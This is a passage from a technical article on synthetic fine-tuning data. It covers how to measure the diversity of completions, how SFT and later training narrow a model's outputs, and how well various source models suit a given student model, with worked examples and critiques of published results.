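A dataset can have varied instructions and almost no variety in the answers to each one. Suppose dataset A has the instructions "Name a city", "Name a fruit", "Name a metal" and "Name a planet", with four completions for each. The source model answers "Paris", "apple", "iron" and "Mars" every time. Dataset B has one instruction, "Name a city", and its 16 completions are "Paris", "Lagos", "Lima" and "Osaka", four times each.

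| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Different instructions | 4 | 1 |
| Different completions among all 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Different completions per instruction | 1 | 4 |

A student trained on A learns to answer "Paris" whenever someone asks for a city, while a student trained on B learns to spread its probability over four cities. Pooling the completions would hide this difference, because the two datasets are equally varied when pooled. Dataset A is plausible, since Gemma-3-27B-it gave only about six distinct answers in every hundred to requests of this kind.

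*From Macro to Micro* (2025) varies instructions and responses separately when selecting fine-tuning data. Variety in the response tokens correlated more strongly with the student's performance than the other kinds of variety it tested. This result concerns responses across a dataset, so it is little help in deciding how many answers a student should learn for one request.

### What each measure counts

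Self-Instruct and Alpaca both filter instructions by ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. For two texts of equal length, the score is the length of that series divided by the length of either text. "Explain why leaves change colour in autumn" and "Explain why hares change colour in autumn" share six of seven words and score 0.86, so the filter would drop the second despite its different subject. It would keep "Why do trees turn yellow before winter?", which means nearly the same as the leaves question but shares only "why" with it and scores 0.14. The filter compares only instructions, so it does not measure how varied the completions are.

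A common measure of variety in completions is distinct n-grams, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. "Leaves turn yellow because chlorophyll breaks down" has six two-word sequences, all different, so it scores 1. If the source model wrote that sentence 100 times, scoring each copy separately would give 1, while pooling the copies would give 6/600, or 0.01. A paper therefore needs to state whether its scores are pooled or calculated separately for each completion. The pooled score also falls as texts get longer, because common pairs such as "of the" recur.

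Self-BLEU measures how much wording each completion shares with the others for the same instruction, so 1 minus Self-BLEU rises with variety. Like distinct n-grams, Self-BLEU counts a paraphrase as something new.

Embedding distance handles paraphrases better. A model converts each text into a vector, and the measure is the average distance between the vectors. It can miss small differences in wording that matter a great deal. For example, two worked solutions that are identical except for their final answers, 6.4 and 6.8, may have vectors that are very close together, even though only one solution is right.

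Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, used embedding distance to choose 6,000 training examples from larger pools, adding an example only if it differed enough from those already chosen. LLaMA 13B scored 6.17 on MT-Bench when trained on these examples, against 5.82 with random ones. With examples from a pool of weaker data, it scored 4.68, against 4.34. But in the paper's other comparisons, the model scored 4.93 with 6,000 random examples from the weaker pool. The two random baselines differ by more than the filter's gain, so the result is weak evidence that the filter helped.

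#### The Vendi score

The Vendi score estimates how many truly different texts a set contains. For $n$ completions, it starts from a table $K$ of similarities, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$ add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$
\mathrm{VS} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)
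$$

Terms with $\lambda_i = 0$ count as zero. The score is 1 if all the completions are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common.

Take four completions that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs:

$$
\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Each block of ones contributes one eigenvalue of 1/2 and one of 0. The entropy is $-2 \times \tfrac12 \ln \tfrac12 = \ln 2$, so the score is $e^{\ln 2} = 2$, and the four completions count as two.

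An average distance would not show this grouping. Of the six pairs among the four completions, two have distance 0 and four have distance 1, for an average of 0.67. Four completions with a distance of 0.67 between every pair have the same average, but their Vendi score is about 3.5.

The score depends heavily on the similarity measure. Two answers to the same question usually share vocabulary and subject. If the similarity between the two pairs above were 0.5 instead of 0, the eigenvalues would be 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score would fall to about 1.75. Vendi scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same similarity measure and number of samples.

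To measure variety per instruction, a developer can have the source model generate ten completions for each of a few hundred instructions, using the dataset's sampling settings. The developer can then compute the score separately for each instruction's completions and average the results. A single score over all the completions would also reflect the variety of the instructions.

### How a narrow dataset narrows the student

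In the earlier example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raised the share of answers that open with "Sure" from 80% to 94%. If a source model writes a dataset at that temperature, a student that matches the data learns to open with "Sure" 94% of the time. If users then also sample the student at 0.5, the share rises to 99.6%, and the alternative opening falls to one answer in 257, from one in five originally.

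Repeated training on a single completion per instruction also pushes the student toward certainty about that completion. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, point out that the ideal loss would average over all the source model's answers, while the usual procedure uses a single sample. Single samples drawn at a temperature of 1 can still show the source model's full range across thousands of similar instructions, but not for any one instruction.

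Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe two ways that training can reduce the variety of a model's outputs. The student may neglect patterns that are rare in the data, and it may forget alternatives it learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned several models on Alpaca and other data, and the range of outputs narrowed. Three of the models (OLMo-2-13B, Mistral-12B and Pythia-12B) had completed only pretraining, so earlier preference training could not have caused the narrowing in those three.

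SFT doesn't always narrow a model, though. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys, where many people had answered each question. They measured the probability that two independent answers to the same question match:

$$
C(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)^2
$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. For a model that gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, this is $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. Before training, three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did, taking the median over questions and demographic groups. After about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey.

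Training on human solutions also moved all four models toward the human level of variety in computer programs. Before that training, both Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied than people's, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones.

Small datasets could make repetition worse. Early in training, one model that began close to the human level on the General Social Survey repeated itself 2.2 times as often as people did, before it recovered.

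Skobelev and colleagues also proved that, for a target distribution $p$ and a model distribution $q$,

$$
|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}
$$

If the KL divergence is 0.01, the two matching probabilities differ by at most 0.1. This limit is informative for a survey answer with a few options. But the divergence can easily exceed 1 over a completion of several hundred tokens, and the formula then sets no limit on the difference.

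These experiments used human answers. If training on varied human answers can make a model's output more varied, training on answers from a source model that nearly always gives the same one should make it less varied by the same process.

### What changes after instruction tuning

Asking a model to sample from a stated probability distribution is a clear test because the correct proportions are known. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to sample from five such distributions, including a fair coin and a 70/30 choice, with 200 calls for each. They scored the results by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and observed probabilities. A perfect match scores 0, and a model that always picks the 70% option in the 70/30 choice scores 0.3.

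| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

(The gaps were calculated from unrounded figures.) The tuned models did worse on average in every family, though the tuned Llama model did better than its base model on the 70/30 choice. In a similar test, GPT-4o's average distance from the target was 0.52 when it sampled one answer per call and 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities, so the failure isn't due to an inability to identify the target.

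Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided sampling noise by calculating the probability that a model assigns to each whole number when asked for a random one. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model was further from uniform. For numbers from 1 to 30, Gemma 3 4B's distance from uniform rose from 0.135 to 0.966 after tuning, and the tuned model almost always chose 17. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, which included two example answers for the base models and none for the tuned models.

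The pattern also holds for reasoning. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) collected up to 32 traces per math problem from Qwen, OLMo and Nemotron models and computed the Vendi score for each problem. In all three families, the instruction-tuned model's traces were more alike than the base model's. Much of the base models' extra variety came from wrong traces, which differed from one another more than the correct ones did.

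Results from measures of wording are less consistent. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) had three pairs of base and tuned models write five explanations for each answer on three question sets. After tuning, distinct two-word sequences were less common in six of the nine comparisons and more common in three, while variety between explanations, measured by 1 minus Self-BLEU, fell in all nine. On one set, they also compared only questions where both models chose the same answer, and cut the explanations to equal length. Variety between explanations still fell, by 0.012 to 0.069, compared with 0.041 to 0.088 in the full comparison on that set. Differences in length and in the chosen answer may therefore explain part of the drop.

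A model's stories can become more similar while their wording becomes more varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 stories per prompt from each version of Olmo 3 7B, a model whose developers released every stage of its training. Between the base model and the final reasoning model, a length-adjusted count of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone using only the n-gram count would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse.

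### Separating the data from later training

Most comparisons between a base model and its tuned version don't isolate the effect of SFT, because the tuned version has usually also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, and often through reinforcement learning. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of creative writing, found that DPO reduced the variety of two OLMo models' stories much more than SFT did.

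Jang and colleagues measured OLMo 2 after each training stage. The average distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT accounts for about 40% of the total increase. Continued training of Qwen2.5 on code and other text without instructions didn't increase the distance, so more training alone doesn't explain the narrowing.

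Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 over 15 tasks. Their results suggest that the training data determine how much SFT reduces the variety of a model's outputs. The completions for the reasoning version ("Think") came from two source models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The data for the direct-answer version ("Instruct") came from a wider range of sources. The table gives each stage's effect on average embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

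| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining variety | 38 | 34 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of source models, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and the two datasets also differ in their tasks and in whether the completions include reasoning. The second round of SFT restored a median of 40% of the variety that the first had removed, which fits Skobelev and colleagues' finding that SFT can widen a model's output. By the end of training, the two versions had nearly the same amount of variety left, so broader SFT data may not preserve variety through the later stages.

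A cleaner design changes only the completions. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) sampled 50,000 math answers from gpt-oss-120b at temperature 0.6 and 50,000 at 1.0, and trained the same student on each set. The answers sampled at 1.0 were harder for the student to fit but gave consistently better results. This shows that low-temperature data can reduce performance, but it doesn't show how varied the student's own answers became.

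#### Diverse and similar traces from one pool

In September 2026, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested whether varied reasoning in the SFT data helps a model that goes on to reinforcement learning. In that later stage, the model attempts problems, software checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The experiment had four steps:

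1. Software converted each correct solution in a pool into a "fingerprint", a list of numbers describing which kinds of reasoning step it contains, where they occur and which follow which.
2. For the diverse set, the software grouped the fingerprints and repeatedly picked the solution farthest from those it had already chosen. For the similar set, it picked solutions near the centre of one dense region.
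3. Two copies of the same model trained on equally large sets, one diverse and one similar.
4. Both copies then went through the same reinforcement learning.

The main measure was pass@8, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts. On puzzle types missing from the SFT data, the copy of OLMo3-7B that started from the diverse set scored 16.9 points higher than the other copy. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other copy missed, and missed 53 that the other solved.

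The diverse set still did better when one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, wrote every solution, which is the setup most relevant to an ordinary synthetic dataset. Models trained on the diverse set scored 3.4 to 6.2 points higher in average pass@8 across ten math benchmarks, with 10,000, 25,000 or 50,000 training examples. A developer can therefore gain from varied completions without adding a second source model.

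After the same reinforcement learning on puzzles, Qwen3 students that started with diverse data also gave correct answers that varied 15% to 17% more in wording than those from Qwen3 students that didn't.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from how this kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the outcomes. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest therefore has no groups of attempts with mixed results. A model with an even chance on every problem is also right half the time, but with eight attempts per problem, $1 - 2 \times 0.5^8$, or about 99%, of its groups are mixed. Before reinforcement learning, an OLMo model trained on diverse data had mixed results on 35 of 64 math problems (54.7%), compared with 30 (46.9%) for one trained on less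 diverse data. This fits the explanation, although a difference of five problems is small.

The large gains should also be interpreted with caution. The similar set is deliberately narrow, which makes it a weak baseline. The method's gains in average score over random selection and four other selection methods were between 1.2% and 10.8% in relative terms on three public collections of reasoning data. The main OLMo result comes from single runs. The software selected from the whole pool, so the similar set may also have covered a narrower range of problems, in which case the variety of instructions differed too.

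### When narrow completions are wanted

Some variety consists of mistakes, which a developer should want to lose. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss in variety remained when they compared only correct answers. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the loss came from removing wrong programs. On math, 57% to 64% remained, and on a test of following format instructions, 83% remained, which means that the models had also lost many acceptable answers.

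When a task has one right answer and one required format, such as copying the total from an invoice, the student should learn to give nearly identical completions. The earlier results on form and predictability suggest that a consistent style can also help on ordinary requests.

Even for such tasks, narrow answers reduce the value of sampling a model several times. On grade-school math, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Olmo base model's score by 24% and the Think model's by only 0.4%. Think was still far more accurate on a single attempt, at 93% compared with 56% for the base model. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered every model's score because that answer was often the misconception.

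Sometimes only the wording should vary. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) pairs each question with several answers that have the same meaning but different wording, and checks automatically that they agree. A student model trained this way could score well on distinct n-grams even though its answers to a question all mean the same thing. That would suit a factual question but not a request for ten story ideas.

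Narrowing does the most harm in creative work and on questions where people reasonably disagree. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested subjects, the Think model's completions were 78% less varied than the base model's.

When a model has to simulate people or chance events, its answers need to vary in the right proportions. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers from each model on 448 problems with known distributions, and counted how often a statistical test could not distinguish the answers from true samples. No model passed on more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed on about 15%, while the much smaller Qwen3.5 2B passed on about 18%. A model that answered at random could have a high Vendi score and still fail this test, so completions for such tasks need to be checked against the target distribution.

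## Testing whether the source model suits the student

How well a source model suits a student depends on the student, unlike the length, style and variety of the answers, but many developers ignore this and use the strongest model available. Meta, for example, tuned Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in that family. Choosing a source this way assumes that the model with the best answers also writes the best training data. Researchers can test this assumption by keeping the instructions and the student fixed and changing only the source model.

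### Twenty source models and five students

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran this test on 20 source models in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. Nineteen open models from six families answered the same 100,000 instructions with greedy decoding, and the researchers trained five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers. They tested GPT-4, the twentieth source, in a separate comparison. Each student's score is the average of its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and its uncorrected win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. Both win rates are against versions of GPT-4.

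In five of the six families, a smaller model was on average a better source than a larger one. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Smaller source | Larger source | Average student score with the smaller | Average student score with the larger | Students that did better with the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | 11.4 | 10.5 | 4 of 5 |
| Phi-3 Small (7B) | Phi-3 Medium (14B) | 5.1 | 3.7 | 5 of 5 |
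| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | 6.6 | 6.5 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen2 72B | 6.6 | 5.2 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 9.2 | 4 of 5 |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. When Xu and colleagues trained one student on four random samples of 80,000 instructions, its score ranged from 12.5 to 13.4. The Llama difference is well within that noise and the Qwen2.5 difference is doubtful, but the other three are more convincing.

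Small sources aren't better in general either, so size within a family is a poor guide to choosing a source. Qwen2.5 72B beat Qwen2.5 7B for all five students and had the highest average of any source, at 12.2. Its advantage was greater with a larger student, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 30.3 after training on answers from the 72B model and 22.3 after training on answers from the 7B model.

Two of the students, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, did best with answers from their own instruction-tuned versions. This doesn't help a developer, who could just use the tuned version, but it suggests that familiar answers are easier to learn from. But being from the same family as the student isn't enough to make a source model suitable. Llama 3.2 3B scored 5.4 with answers from Llama 3.1 70B and 10.8 with answers from Gemma 2 9B.

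GPT-4 came last of seven sources in a separate comparison, which used a different set of 100,000 instructions and one student, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B. The student averaged 5.72 when trained on GPT-4's answers and 14.90 when trained on Gemma 2 9B's. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers were shorter and that the judges therefore rated the student lower. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the length-corrected win rates differ just as much, at 6.6% and 16.1%. A bias toward the style of the judges' own model family can't explain the gap either, because the judges were GPT models and that bias would have helped the student trained on GPT-4's answers.

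GPT-4 had looked like an excellent source in the 2023 Alpaca comparison, but the alternative there was text-davinci-003.

### Compatibility-Adjusted Reward

Training a student on 19 sets of answers to find the best one is impractical for most developers, so Xu and colleagues looked for a score that predicts the ranking before training. They first tried averaging a reward model's scores over each source's answers. A reward model estimates how much people would like an answer. This average reward, $r$, is the same for every student, so it can't measure how well a source suits a particular one.

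To include the student, they borrowed the idea of weighing an investment's return against its risk. The reward is the return. The risk is $L$, the untuned student's average loss on the answers, which is high when the student finds them improbable. The score should equal the plain reward if the loss is zero and fall as the loss rises. Dividing the reward by a growing penalty does both:

$$
\mathrm{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}
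$$

CAR stands for Compatibility-Adjusted Reward, and $\beta$ sets how much the loss counts. Xu and colleagues used $\beta = 3$.

Suppose source A has an average reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5, and source B has a reward of 15 and a loss of 0.9. A scores $10/2.5 = 4.00$ and B scores $15/3.7 \approx 4.05$, so B is narrowly ahead. B needs about 48% more reward than A to make up for its higher loss.

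The result depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers, so only the differences between rewards are meaningful. Adding 10 to every reward preserves those differences but reverses the ranking, with A then scoring 8.0 and B 6.8. It is also unclear whether $L$ is a sum or an average. The paper's formula sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, while its text describes an average loss. The researchers probably used the average per token, because with totals in the hundreds, the 1 in the denominator would hardly matter and changing $\beta$ would barely affect the ranking.

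CAR predicted the ranking of the sources well, with a rank correlation of 0.889 averaged over the five students, but the reward alone reached 0.871. Average answer length reached 0.59, and perplexity under the student 0.43. With a weaker reward model, CAR averaged 0.798, slightly below the 0.804 for that model's reward alone. Nearly all of CAR's predictive power therefore comes from the reward model. The study gives good evidence that bigger sources aren't always better, but only weak evidence that compatibility is the reason.

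### Choosing the best-fitting answer to each instruction

A source can suit a student on one instruction and not on the next. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, therefore select individual answers. Their method, GRAPE, works as follows:

1. Collect several good answers to each instruction, from existing datasets or by sampling several source models.
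2. Run each answer through the untuned student once and compute the probability that the student gives it.
3. Keep the answer with the highest probability.
4. Train the student on the selected answers with ordinary SFT.

The selection needs no extra training, but the developer has to repeat it for every new student.

In the main controlled experiment, the researchers took about 80,000 coding, math and logic problems and added roughly ten answers to each from six source models. They filtered the new answers by final result, so the method mostly chose among correct solutions. The table gives the average of nine coding and math scores. Every training set had the same number of answers per problem, except the one with three times as many.

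| Student | Original answers | Llama 3.1 405B only | Random answers, three times as many | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE beat the strongest source, Llama 3.1 405B, by 2.7 to 13.8 points. Its gain of 11.6 points over the original answers for Qwen2.5 7B is probably overstated, because that student's two scores on TheoremQA, one of the tests, are identical to those of the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B. This looks like a copying error. Without TheoremQA, the gain is 7.4 points.

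The most useful comparison is with a random selection of the same size, which the researchers included in a second experiment. They took 350,400 instructions, each with at least two different answers, from the data behind Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 when trained on GRAPE's choices, 32.8 on random answers and 30.8 on the least probable ones. (The results table labels the least probable answers "Highest", apparently by mistake.) The order was the same for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Two of the six scores in the average come from a judge, but GRAPE also beat random selection on the other four, by 3.2 points for Llama, 3.9 for Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen.

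GRAPE may have picked most of its answers from one or two good sources, in which case a developer could get the same benefit by choosing those sources. To test it within one source, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per instruction from Qwen2.5 72B and used GRAPE to choose among them. Mistral 7B had a length-corrected win rate of 28.1% when trained on the chosen answers, compared with 25.8% when trained on Xu and colleagues' answers from the same source. The uncorrected win rate rose much more, from 24.3% to 33.1%, so the student probably also wrote longer answers. Some of the gain may come from the sampling, because Xu and colleagues had used greedy decoding and found that sampling at a higher temperature made better training data.

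The researchers' explanation is that well-fitting answers preserve more of what the student learned in pretraining, but one of their measurements gives this little support. Llama 3.1 8B's weights moved almost the same distance in training on the most probable answers (8.196) as on the least probable (8.202).

### Total or average log-probability

"The answer with the highest probability" can mean the answer with the highest total log-probability or the one with the highest average per token, and these can be different answers. Suppose a student gives a 20-token answer an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and a 60-token answer an average of −0.3. The 60-token answer has the higher average, but its total is −18, which is lower than the 20-token answer's total of −10.

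| | 20-token answer | 60-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average per token | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | −10 | −18 |
| Perplexity | 1.65 | 1.35 |

The short answer has the higher total, since the student is $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, times as likely to produce that exact text as the long one. The long answer has the higher average because the student finds its tokens easier to predict. Every extra token lowers the total, so selecting answers by total tends to fill a dataset with short ones.

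GRAPE describes ranking answers by their conditional probability and doesn't mention dividing by length so, read literally, it uses the total log-probability. Three later papers, *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025), *LARK* (2026) and *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), each describe GRAPE with a formula that uses the average log-probability per token. *The Signal is in the Steps* also describes the average as proportional to the total, which is true only for answers of equal length. The GRAPE student's win rates suggest longer answers, which fits the average better. Anyone reproducing the method should check the code and report which version they used.

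Length also affects average log-probability. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) scored reasoning traces from four source models and found that the average log-probability rose with the length of the trace. Yet the selected traces averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones about 15,400. The paper attributes this to the length of the reasoning steps. If the first token of each step is hard to predict, a trace with a few long steps will have a higher average than one with many short steps, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Before trusting a selection, a developer should compare the lengths of the selected and rejected answers.

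### Estimating how much an answer would change the student

*When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested more strictly than the earlier studies whether stronger source models are more useful for training. Nine source models answered math problems, and the researchers kept only the problems that all nine had solved. They trained Qwen2.5 students of three sizes on each source's answers. Sources that scored higher on the tests did not consistently produce better students, even though every training answer was correct.

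The restriction rules out errors as an explanation, but it also removes the hard problems, where a strong source is most useful. On DeepScaleR, the hardest of the three sets, only 11,258 of 39,315 problems remained.

Hu and colleagues then built a method that selects answers by how large a change they would require in the student. Training changes a weight matrix by a gradient, to which each token contributes its internal representation $z$ combined with an error signal $g$. The squared size of the gradient is a sum over pairs of tokens:

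$$
\lVert \nabla_W \mathcal{L} \rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} (z_i \cdot z_j)(g_i \cdot g_j)
$$

Two tokens add to the change when both their representations and their errors point in similar directions. Computing this exactly for every candidate answer would be expensive, so the researchers approximate it with quantities from a single pass through the student:

$$
S = (1-\lambda)\, d_A^2\, \lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 + \lambda\, d_A d_Q\, (\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q)
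$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_Q$ are the student's average loss per token on the answer and the question. $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are the averages of its token representations for each, with every representation first scaled to length 1, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. A low score means the student can learn the answer with a small change.

The method sorts the answers to each question by this score and picks one at random from the lowest fifth. Training runs for three rounds, and the method rescores the answers with the updated student between rounds. The answers to the math problems came from 30 source models, and the researchers removed the wrong answers first. Qwen2.5 3B averaged 52.4 over six tests with this method and 49.1 with the best alternative, and the gains at 0.5B and 7B were similar. However, the main results don't include random selection or the strongest source alone, so they don't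 show how much a developer would gain over the usual practice.

In the same comparison, Qwen2.5 7B scored 20.6% on grade-school math after training on answers selected by perplexity and 89.4% with the new method. The perplexity baseline probably selected the answers that the student found least likely, so its low score probably doesn't count against GRAPE. Hu and colleagues also ranked answers by the exact size of the gradient. For the 7B student, this ranking had a correlation of 0.844 with the ranking by their score and −0.838 with the ranking by perplexity. Their score and perplexity both rise with the student's loss, so the two rankings should mostly agree. The near-opposite correlations suggest that the perplexity ranking was reversed.

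### Letting the student supply the style

*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents TESSY, a method that creates answers better suited to the student instead of selecting from existing ones. In each answer, the student writes the words that connect the reasoning, such as "Okay, let's see" or "Alternatively", and the source model writes the parts that solve the problem.

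1. The student starts the reasoning and writes up to 20 tokens.
2. A small classifier finds where the stylistic words end, and the software discards everything after that point.
3. The source model continues from there, also for up to 20 tokens at a time, until a second classifier finds that it has moved from solving the problem to stylistic words. The software discards those words and switches back to the student.
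4. When the reasoning is complete, the student writes the final answer alone.

To train the classifiers, the researchers had the source model mark the stylistic passages in 100,000 pieces of reasoning from each model. The source model wrote about 78% of the tokens in the finished data.

The test used Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, as the student and gpt-oss-120b as the source model. All the training sets used the same 80,000 programming questions, and the table shows the share of test problems solved.

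| Training data for Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench V5 | LiveCodeBench Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 25.4% | 18.8% |
| Source model's answers | 41.3% | 22.1% | 8.7% |
| Student's reasoning, source model's final answer | 35.3% | 21.4% | 14.0% |
| Student's own answers, selected by the source model | 54.6% | 26.1% | 18.3% |
| TESSY | 62.9% | 36.7% | 25.4% |

Training on answers from a stronger source model made the student worse, as did training on an equal mix of the source model's answers and the student's own. Training on TESSY's answers made it better. TESSY's advantage over the source model's own answers depended on how closely that model was related to the student: 16.8 points with gpt-oss-120b, 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1, and 1.1 with Qwen3-235B, which is related to the student.

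Style may not account for the whole difference, because TESSY's answers are also shorter. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, they solved 11 percentage points more of OJBench than gpt-oss-120b did alone. With 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b did slightly better. The researchers tested the students with the 40,000-token limit, so those trained on gpt-oss-120b's longer reasoning may have reached the limit more often.

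The damage also depends on the student's earlier training. When Huang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on gpt-oss-120b's answers, it improved, and training it on TESSY's answers instead raised its OJBench score by only another 0.4 points. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also gained a little from the source model's answers. The warning therefore applies mainly to small models that already have their own reasoning style.

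### The strongest source with the weakest student

Reasoning length also mattered in a September 2026 study by Wu, Xiao and colleagues, *Learning to Learn from Context*. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to answer questions about long documents and tested it on CL-bench, where an answer counts only if it meets every requirement on a checklist. Three source models answered the same questions. The lengths are medians in tokens.

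| Source model | Source's score | Student's score | Source's reasoning length | Student's reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 3,764 | 4,109 |

Training on any of the three sources improved the student, which scored 13.7% beforehand. Kimi-K3 was the strongest source but produced the weakest student, although that student solved only about two fewer of the 1,899 tasks than GLM-5.2's. Each student reasoned for about as long as its source did. Kimi-K3 can reach good answers in fairly few steps, but its student learned to be brief while remaining less accurate than Kimi-K3.

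One task asked the model to play a grumpy neighbor who avoids personal questions. The student trained on Kimi-K3's answers reasoned for 155 tokens and overlooked that rule. The one trained on Qwen3.8's answers reasoned for 408 tokens, went through the rules one by one and followed that one. A reinforcement learning experiment also suggests that this student needs to reason at length. Adding a penalty for long reasoning cut the median length from 10,481 tokens to 4,012 and the score from 24.6% to 20.9%.

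The best source model is also related to the student, so its advantage could come from a familiar style as well as from longer reasoning. The study can't separate these two explanations because it compares only three sources.

The choice of source affected skills that the data weren't meant to teach. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the student scored 57.7% before training, 71.7% after training on Qwen3.8's answers and 55.7% after training on GLM-5.2's.

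### Can a student learn from answers it already finds likely?

All these methods, apart from TESSY, favor answers that the student already finds probable, and there is an obvious objection. A token that already has a probability of 0.99 has almost nothing left to teach. In the extreme case, the student trains on its own unfiltered samples, and the average update is exactly zero:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0
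$$

The experiments all indicate that making the answers as familiar as possible to the student is a bad goal. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on answers from a tuned copy of the same model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 with these answers, compared with 36.8 with the original ones. They attribute the difference to the copy's lack of variety. Huang and colleagues found that training the student on its own best answers barely changed it. Hu and colleagues got better results by sampling from the lowest-scoring fifth of the answers than by always taking the lowest-scoring one.

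GRAPE avoids most of the problem because its candidate answers come from other, usually stronger, models. It uses the student's preferences only to choose among several good answers. TESSY goes further by having the source model generate the difficult tokens.

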